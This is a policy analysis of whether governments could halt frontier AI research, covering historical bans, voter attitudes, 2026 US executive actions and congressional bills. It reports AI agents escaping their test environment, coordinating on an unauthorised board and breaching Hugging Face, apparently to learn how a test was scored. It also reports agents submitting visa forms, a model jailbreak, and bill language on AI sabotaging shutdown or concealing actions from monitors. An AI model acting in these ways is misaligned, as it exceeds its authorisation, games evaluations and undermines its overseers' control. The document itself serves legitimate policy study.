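| Gain-of-function policy after COVID-19 | A pandemic of disputed origin | Over 5 years to an order, over 6 to detailed rules | A small number of laboratories | Yes, for federal grants | Too early to tell |
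| Human cloning | Dolly the sheep, 1997 | 2 weeks for US funding; 4 years for the European protocol; no US federal ban | Almost nobody, unless the ban covered embryo research | Partly; a secret attempt is hard to find, but genetic tests could identify a clone | Yes |
| Nuclear freeze | New missiles and fear of war | No freeze; 7 years to a treaty on one class of missiles | Armed forces and weapons makers | Yes, with inspectors on site | 31 years in force |
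| Ozone | A theory in 1974, a hole in 1985 | 4 years to a US ban on most sprays; 13 years to a treaty, 2 of them after the hole | Chemical companies, which had substitutes coming | Yes, from trade records and the air | Yes, and governments tightened it |
| Nuclear power | Partial meltdown, 1979 | Weeks for safety orders and the licensing pause | Utilities and reactor makers | Yes, at known sites | Pause about 1 year; safety rules much longer |

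The 2014 pause, Clinton's order and the halt in reactor licensing needed no new law because officials could withhold federal funding or licences that the work required. AI developers rely mainly on private money, and American law does not require them to get a licence before a training run. A president who wanted to stop a run quickly would have to find some other power or wait for Congress.

The ozone treaty and the cloning bans also fit a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg, as recalled by a commenter on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". The missile treaty is a partial exception. Both superpowers wanted their missiles, but each could give up a whole class and still keep thousands of other warheads. A state that gave up frontier AI research would have much less to fall back on.

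These are well-known episodes that people tend to cite in arguments about AI. They aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often democracies succeed. Including leaded petrol would make the record look worse, since doctors warned about it in the 1920s and the United States did not finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996. Including climate change would make it look worse still, and fossil fuels are closer to AI in commercial value than anything in the table. Of the five technologies, nuclear power was probably worth the most to business, and its official pause was the shortest.

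### Whether voters reward prevention

A halt to AI research would be a preventive measure, and politicians may get little credit for prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using American natural disasters. They combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending, covering nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They checked whether the president's party did better in a county when it had received more disaster money than usual in the three years before an election, controlling for the damage, national swings and the party's previous vote there.

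When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning, had no measurable effect on the vote. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for public work such as clearing debris.

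Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that a 1% increase in a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Nationally, that meant spending about $6.7 million to avoid about $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 saved per dollar spent. Including savings in later years, the total is about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear on the projects.

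The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra also warn that the next dollar would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. Still, from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

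Voters may value disaster prevention even if their behaviour suggests indifference. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. Respondents preferred imaginary governors who had spent more on prevention, and they mostly kept their views after reading arguments for the other side. The sample was not random, but in actual votes, ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

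Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it. Relief efforts get television coverage, while a stronger levee attracts little attention. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness.

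This explanation fits both sets of results better than the idea that voters care only about relief. It is only limited reassurance about AI, though. A government could hardly halt frontier research unnoticed, so lack of publicity would not be the problem, but voters would also notice the losses and would not see the benefit.

### When disasters change the law

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, harmful event that brings a problem to the attention of the public and officials at the same time. John Kingdon, who popularised the idea in the 1980s, argued that such events create a brief opportunity for new policy, but that a policy is adopted only if a worked-out proposal already exists and the political mood favours it.

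Thomas Birkland tested the idea on hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that disasters matter more when an organised group is ready to use them. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Hurricanes had no comparable group pressing for prevention, and after Three Mile Island two organised camps opposed each other.

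Healy and Malhotra's figures suggest that most disasters don't create an opportunity for policy change. Counties that suffered more damage did not get significantly more preparedness money afterwards. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, was big enough to be an exception. Experts had called California's flood defences a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but voters there approved $4.1 billion for flood control only after Katrina, in 2006. Congress also put $3.6 billion into levees and other flood control.

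The concern did not last, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection the top concern. Part of that drop comes from a change in the question, since people could name two priorities the first time, but the drop is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, when the federal government began a levee project that it planned to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck.

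A halt on AI would need political support for years after the accident that prompted it. Laws that set up an agency, a budget and regular inspections are more likely to last after interest fades than a pause that legislators must keep renewing.

### Whether a warning shot would work for AI

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares argues against relying on warning shots, basing his case on the failure to ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19. The July 2026 policy weakens his example, because the United States has now stopped funding the most dangerous experiments. But it gives optimists little support, because the rules mainly restrict one country's funding and took more than six years, a very long time at the pace AI is improving.

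Critics of Soares also cited the response to the September 11 attacks, the repair of computers before the year 2000, the tracking of asteroids and the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. One commenter argued that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because states have much better reasons to want a bomb. Another replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from others and could pressure their allies. A defender of Soares added that controlling AI would be harder than anything governments have achieved, so past successes don't settle the matter.

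Some AI safety advocates compare AI to nuclear weapons for a different reason. Most disasters kill people other than politicians, so politicians can wait for one before acting. But a nuclear war could kill the leaders themselves, and so could an uncontrolled superintelligence. On this view, governments can act before an accident if they understand the threat, as they understood the atomic bomb before anyone had exploded one.

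But understanding the bomb made governments build it. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to give up nuclear weapons, but they could not agree whether inspection or disarmament should come first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later, and the arms race went on for four decades. Fear for their own lives probably made leaders more careful about using the weapons, but they still built more because each side felt safer with the bomb than without it.

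That motive would disappear if leaders believed that a superintelligence would kill its owners too. The comparison is therefore much more encouraging if governments accept that AI could escape anyone's control than if they see it as a weapon they can master. Yudkowsky also notes that bombs, unlike AI, "did not produce streams of gold". Governments save money by giving up missiles, but may lose a great deal of it by giving up more capable AI.

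In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that there may never be a useful warning, meaning a failure that is both frightening and survivable. People can dismiss a weak AI system's failed attempt to escape from a laboratory because it was harmless, while a system strong enough to succeed might leave nobody able to respond.

People could also draw the wrong lesson from an incident. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the real danger was bad people rather than AI, and that the companies must quickly build an AI that can defend against pandemics. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and showing that an AI had helped design a virus would be even harder. Even when the cause is clear, as when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, people can use an incident to argue for better computer security as easily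 as for a halt.

People with a plan ready can use a crisis to carry it out, even if the crisis has little to do with the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow its government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Politicians who were ready could similarly use a small AI accident to pass a ban on superintelligence.

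Iraq is an awkward model because it shows how easily a shock can lead to bad policy. People who want to speed up AI can prepare plans too. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, frightened Americans demanded more rockets and more scientists. Congress passed a large education act within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget roughly tripled by 1959. An AI accident in China, or a sudden Chinese lead, could produce a similar response.

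Advocates of a halt have a plan in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but they would have to rewrite parts of it if the warning came after AI had taken over much of the research.

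## What the Trump administration did in 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration made Anthropic take its two most capable models offline, without needing a new law. The administration was worried about hacking and did not restrict training. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. By December, the administration had added voluntary commitments, a task force and talks with China, but none of these could stop a training run.

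### The June 2 executive order

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that set up a way for the government to test powerful models before companies release them. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had seemed ready to sign that draft and had invited top AI executives, but then abruptly postponed the signing.

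The delay produced a weaker order. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14.

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for an assessment of a model they are still building, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose who else gets early access.

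All of this is optional for the developer. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, gives his view that America must lead in AI "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation".

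The order would do little to reveal uncontrolled self-improvement. Its test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could greatly speed up AI research without qualifying as a covered frontier model. The 30-day period also comes before a release, so it would not apply to a model that a company kept for its own research.

However, the clause against licensing applies only to that section of the order. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

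### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with safeguards against misuse, and gave a smaller group access to Mythos with some of those safeguards lifted. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

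Anthropic did not say how many hours it was given to comply. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models late that evening, so complying took less than seven hours.

The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic shut out Americans too because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Otherwise, it would have had to establish the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software or automated agents, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the controls can cover this indirect use.

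The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood from officials that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that could let Fable help find weaknesses in software. The company replied that the method was narrow, that it had turned up only a few minor, known weaknesses, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The government had published no evidence, so this account is hard to check.

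The administration had not published the order or named its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. Under that law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, whereas this order apparently covered every foreign national. According to Greenberg Traurig, it was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

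More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering their work on defending computer systems, Cyber Security News (2026) reports. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a select group of approved organisations use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. DW gives the terms from his letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to:

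- look for security risks and address them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The company restored global access to Fable the next day. Cooperation was voluntary for other developers under the June 2 order, but Anthropic now had to cooperate to keep selling its best models.

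### Access, not training

The order controlled who could use two models, Fable and Mythos. It did not forbid Anthropic from training new models or automating its research, and the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Anthropic's American employees could still lawfully use Fable and Mythos, but its foreign employees could not. This must have disrupted some internal work, though Anthropic gave no estimate of how much.

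The 18-day suspension fell between Anthropic's February and August measurements of how much of its research Claude led. An interruption that short would hardly show up in figures taken six months apart, but it did not reverse the rise in Claude's share.

A harsher export order could do more damage. Letting a foreign employee use controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so the Commerce Department could try to bar foreign staff, on whom American laboratories depend, from all frontier research. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought that even the June directive would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home. But export controls are poorly suited to stopping American citizens who train a model in an American data centre and keep it there, because they are not exporting anything. A clear power to stop training would probably have to come from Congress. The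 AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt there to prepare for an emergency.

The episode shows that American officials have more leverage over private AI companies than the lack of a licensing system suggests. Officials acted quickly in the earlier cases of gain-of-function research and nuclear power because they already controlled the grants or the licences. In June, Lutnick's department used a trade law to impose a licence requirement on one company overnight, and the company complied.

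The episode is much weaker evidence about self-improvement. The government feared that someone would use the model to attack computers, and cutting off access reduces that danger. It would not stop AI systems from improving themselves inside a laboratory, because that work doesn't depend on customers. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt "all new model deployments", but laboratories could still have kept training models.

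The government's motive is uncertain too. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February, after that refusal, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company went to court. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was a legal attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme concern for national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic itself for advertising how dangerous its models were.

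The administration was willing to impose costs on Anthropic even though investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But officials already disliked Anthropic, and the costs lasted less than three weeks. A government that would do this to one company might not stop the whole industry, especially if the stock market fell as a result.

### The breach of Hugging Face

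The July attack on Hugging Face was a more relevant warning because nobody had told the AI systems to carry it out. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of about 1,200 agents, which it believed were isolated. METR's investigation found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored.

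In several ways, the attack was the kind of warning shot that advocates of a halt had hoped for. It was survivable, Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The breach also happened during development, when self-improvement would take place, so an order like the one in June, which restricted customers' access to released models, would not have stopped it. But the agents were not building a successor, and OpenAI later contained them. The breach is evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents during internal work, but not that OpenAI had lost control of its research as a whole.

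The administration's public response to the attack was slower and more modest than its response to the Fable jailbreak. OpenAI itself paused some of its training after the attack. Trump's June 2 order had already told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. But the main anti-hacking law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so it is easier to apply to a criminal who uses an AI tool than to a company whose AI agents attacked someone without being instructed to.

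Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, addressed this gap in October, after Trump had put him in charge of AI policy. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He was discussing a milder case, in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected bodies patch their systems and to prevent a repeat. He used the case to illustrate why officials were considering mandatory incident reports.

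In response to the summer's failures, the administration moved towards faster reporting and better computer security, but neither would stop a company from running another thousand agents.

### Trump's statements

In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He added that his government would not rein it in and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, Common Dreams reports.

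Trump may not have meant this as a promise to build superintelligence in the usual sense. In the same speech, he said that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake and that American documents would use "super" instead. An executive order of September 29 adopted the new term, so the government's "super intelligence" covers ordinary chatbots as well as the machines that Yudkowsky fears. Common Dreams concluded that Trump did not know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning.

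The speech is better evidence of his attitude to regulation than of his views on machines smarter than people. By November, he was slightly more cautious. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But his policy had not changed, and he still opposed any "globalist regulation".

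### Commitments and investigations

After the UN speech, the administration's efforts went into measures that depend mostly on companies' cooperation or on existing law.

| Measure | Legal force | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with AI companies (September 29) | None | First deadlines at the end of December and January |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation (confirmed September 30) | Can compel companies to provide evidence and can lead to lawsuits | No halt or other restriction on training |
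| Super Intelligence Force (announced October 4) | Advises the president | Recommendations due around February 12, 2027 |
| Justice Department task force (announced November 5) | Coordinates the enforcement of existing laws | One month old |
| US–China dialogue (agreed in September) | None | Leaders discussed it in November; no binding agreement |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. They promised to introduce strong internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, create teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that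 Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to form its team and hire an auditor by December 31. By then, the companies should also announce how they will introduce controls to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", plainly a response to what happened over the summer. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day.

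Auditors with real access might notice self-improvement that outsiders can't see. But under the accord, the companies choose the auditors, and none of the four promises requires a company to stop training if an auditor finds something alarming. A company that broke a promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, which Anthropic's experience in June had shown could hurt a company.

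The FTC's investigation has more legal force. An official confirmed to Reuters that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, and Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The commission enforces laws on competition and on unfair or deceptive business practices. It could sue a company that misled customers about safety, but those laws were not written to govern whether a laboratory may let AI design its successor.

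The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads. The other vice chairs are the government's personnel chief, Scott Kupor, and the Pentagon official Emil Michael, who had publicly attacked Anthropic before the June order. Michael will build the system laboratories will use to report incidents. The four leaders warned companies that late reports and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

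The Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to advise Trump. It commissioned a report from his science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last topic is the closest to the problem of uncontrolled self-improvement. The White House's account of the first meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. However, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter's questions include whether the law should require laboratories to report breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, and what harm excessive regulation might do.

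The Justice Department set up its own task force, mainly to deal with misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. This focus reflects the same assumption as the June order, that the main danger comes from people who misuse AI. The task force's instructions include advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

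### Talks with China

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the two leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments wanted to avoid misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

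After the meeting, Bessent said that both leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements after the talks included this. Even a written version would have covered the use of AI in war and left both countries free to automate AI research.

The incident channel may matter more. In the models of an AI race, a joint halt holds only if both governments are worried enough. A government that hears quickly about the other's accidents may revise its view of the danger, but each side would report only what it chose to. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors in data centres, which the two governments are far from agreeing to.

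### The administration's reasons and its critics' answers

The administration's main reasons for avoiding broad AI rules are that the United States must stay ahead of its rivals, AI brings growth and investment, and regulation would slow both. The White House credits private companies with America's lead and says the government should partner with them. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what he called a costly mixture of state AI laws. He also sees AI as driving the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

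Competition with China is a serious reason, because Chinese companies might catch up within months if only the United States stopped. But the administration has not always put the American lead first. It allows some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China under licence. Ball said he had no words for an administration that favoured exporting advanced chips to China but wanted to ban Britain from using America's best models. The growth of the American industry seems to explain the overall policy at least as well as rivalry with China does.

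A deeper disagreement is over how dangerous AI is. Trump does not share the fear that it could escape human control, according to iDNES.cz, and racing makes sense to someone who thinks the danger is small. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers that the companies themselves say there is a good chance human life ends if they succeed, and he compares their work to Russian roulette. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. If that were the risk of catastrophe in the earlier worked example, both states would gain from a joint halt, but each would still be tempted to break it. A leader who believed Amodei's figure would have reason to seek a verified agreement, while one who dismissed it would see only the drawbacks.

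Critics also doubt that companies will police themselves. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits for frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia's chief executive had shown why Congress must pass laws. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Her objection matters for a halt because it might have to continue after the president who imposed it leaves office.

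The administration's distrust of broad rules can hurt even businesses that share it. Just Security warns that without wider safety regulation, the Commerce Department may be able to issue only one-off private orders like the one in June, which leave companies and the public unsure what the threat is. Anthropic has more reason than any other company to resent the government's power, but it still wants officials to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

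## What American legislators proposed and passed

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law letting officials halt AI research, though four proposals would partly do this. The two with Republican sponsors would let officials act only after an incident or when a catastrophe is imminent. The other two would ban self-improving AI or superintelligence outright, but their known sponsors are all Democrats except Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent. Several states have enacted AI safety laws, but these mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

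| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Human Control Over AI Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | None; the ban lasts until an agency approves the activity | None; the pause starts with the law |
| Threshold | Over $100 million of computing and $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10^26 operations in training | Frontier models; no published figure | "Advanced AI"; no published figure |
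| Power | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use | A new agency licenses training and release | A new department sets rules and approves release |
| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes | Criminal penalties for staff | 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of the company |
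| Effect on self-improvement | Can shut down a released system, with no clear power over training | Can stop it, but late; the reworked bill adds audits | Bans it | Pauses or bans it, depending on the definitions |
| Latest status | In a House committee | July version in a House committee; no text of the reworked bill by November 26 | Not yet introduced on November 18 | Introduced in both chambers, not passed |

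### A switch for released systems

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach of Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself, as Anadolu Agency explains, and officials would check that it had. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

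The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds of incident that would justify an order:

- an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from monitoring;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

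This list would cover many early signs that a company was losing control. But an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill also covers only systems that a company makes available to others, so it would not apply to a laboratory that kept a model to itself and used it to design the next one.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face attack. That is doubtful, because the attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so a court might side with OpenAI.

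The revenue test has a gap too. The bill covers a company only if it earned $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and a model released this year earned nothing last year. If each model counts as a separate technology, the newest ones would not be covered at first. The secretary could close this gap by rule, since the bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and technology. It doesn't require the department to update the definition of an incident, so the exception for testing would probably stay.

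The listed powers concern running a model and giving people access to it. The list is not exhaustive, so the secretary might also try to order a company to stop training, but the company would have good grounds to challenge that order in court. An order to shut down a released model could still slow research if staff relied on the same model. Losing Claude would greatly affect Anthropic, where AI takes part in most of the research.

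Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the switch would help in a real emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion. He expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. He also fears that officials would abuse power over communications technology, and points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems. Legislators dropped a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch partly because of similar fears about free speech.

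Thierer is probably too pessimistic about how fast a shutdown could work, since Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department's June order within hours. Turning off a model that runs on its developer's own servers is fairly easy, but officials first have to know which model to turn off, and OpenAI needed days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The bill would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident. If a system had copied itself to someone else's computers by then, its developer's switch would not turn off the copy. A system sabotaging a shutdown is also one of the events that could trigger an order under the bill, so the order might come when the switch no longer worked.

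The sponsors argue that no law currently requires companies to be able to shut their systems down, and that the government had to rely "awkwardly" on an export law in June. Moran wants AI to keep advancing with people in control of it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares the shutdown switch to brakes that let a car go fast. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, also supports the bill but says more work is needed to address the risk of extinction. The bill would be useful in an emergency involving a released product, but would do much less about research inside a laboratory.

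### A power over research, once disaster is near

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to letting the government stop self-improvement. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also introduced it on July 23. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit that MIRI's draft treaty would set on training runs.

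To use this power, the secretary would have to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident would count, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. Officials could therefore use the power against rapid self-improvement only if they showed that it was about to lead to such an incident.

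Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomes the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier, not "only once a catastrophe is imminent". Waiting that long is the bill's biggest weakness as a check on self-improvement, because if AI is improving quickly without people, the time between the first convincing evidence and a loss of control may be very short.

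Time limits would also make a halt hard to sustain. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, so officials could stop a company for about four and a half months before they needed a fresh finding. They must lift the order once the company meets the order's conditions or the risk has passed. A company could argue that the danger was no longer imminent because it had stopped the work. The secretary could guard against this by requiring proof of control before the work resumes, but the company could contest that requirement at a hearing where the secretary must justify the order.

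The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to their unredacted records at any time. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the organisation would send its findings to the company and the Commerce Department every six months, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the secretary. But a risk would count as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a company that expected its next model to cure diseases could justify a considerable danger.

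Another clause would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies some protection from improvised orders like the one in June, but it would also prevent officials from acting outside the procedure if it proved too slow.

Trahan reworked the bill in November. The new version adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and expands incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The audits would give officials evidence about automated research beyond what the laboratories report about themselves. Trahan released a summary on November 19 but had not released the bill text a week later. Without the text, it is unclear whether bad audit results could lead to a halt before a catastrophe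 was imminent.

### Two outright bans

The Human Control Over AI Act, planned by Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from CNBC's account of Khanna's summary. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Staff who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

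IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that Khanna told NBC he meant AI "that can train itself", which he said was not yet possible. On that definition, the ban would barely affect companies today. Legislators may find it easier to ban something before anyone profits from it, as several countries did with human cloning. But a company could keep a person nominally in charge and claim that its research was not self-improvement. Khanna's plan to license training would help, because the agency could refuse a licence without proving that people no longer directed the research.

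Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September and unveiled it on September 23. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

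Other accounts of the bill describe different criteria. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a system's capacity to deceive people or modify its own functions.

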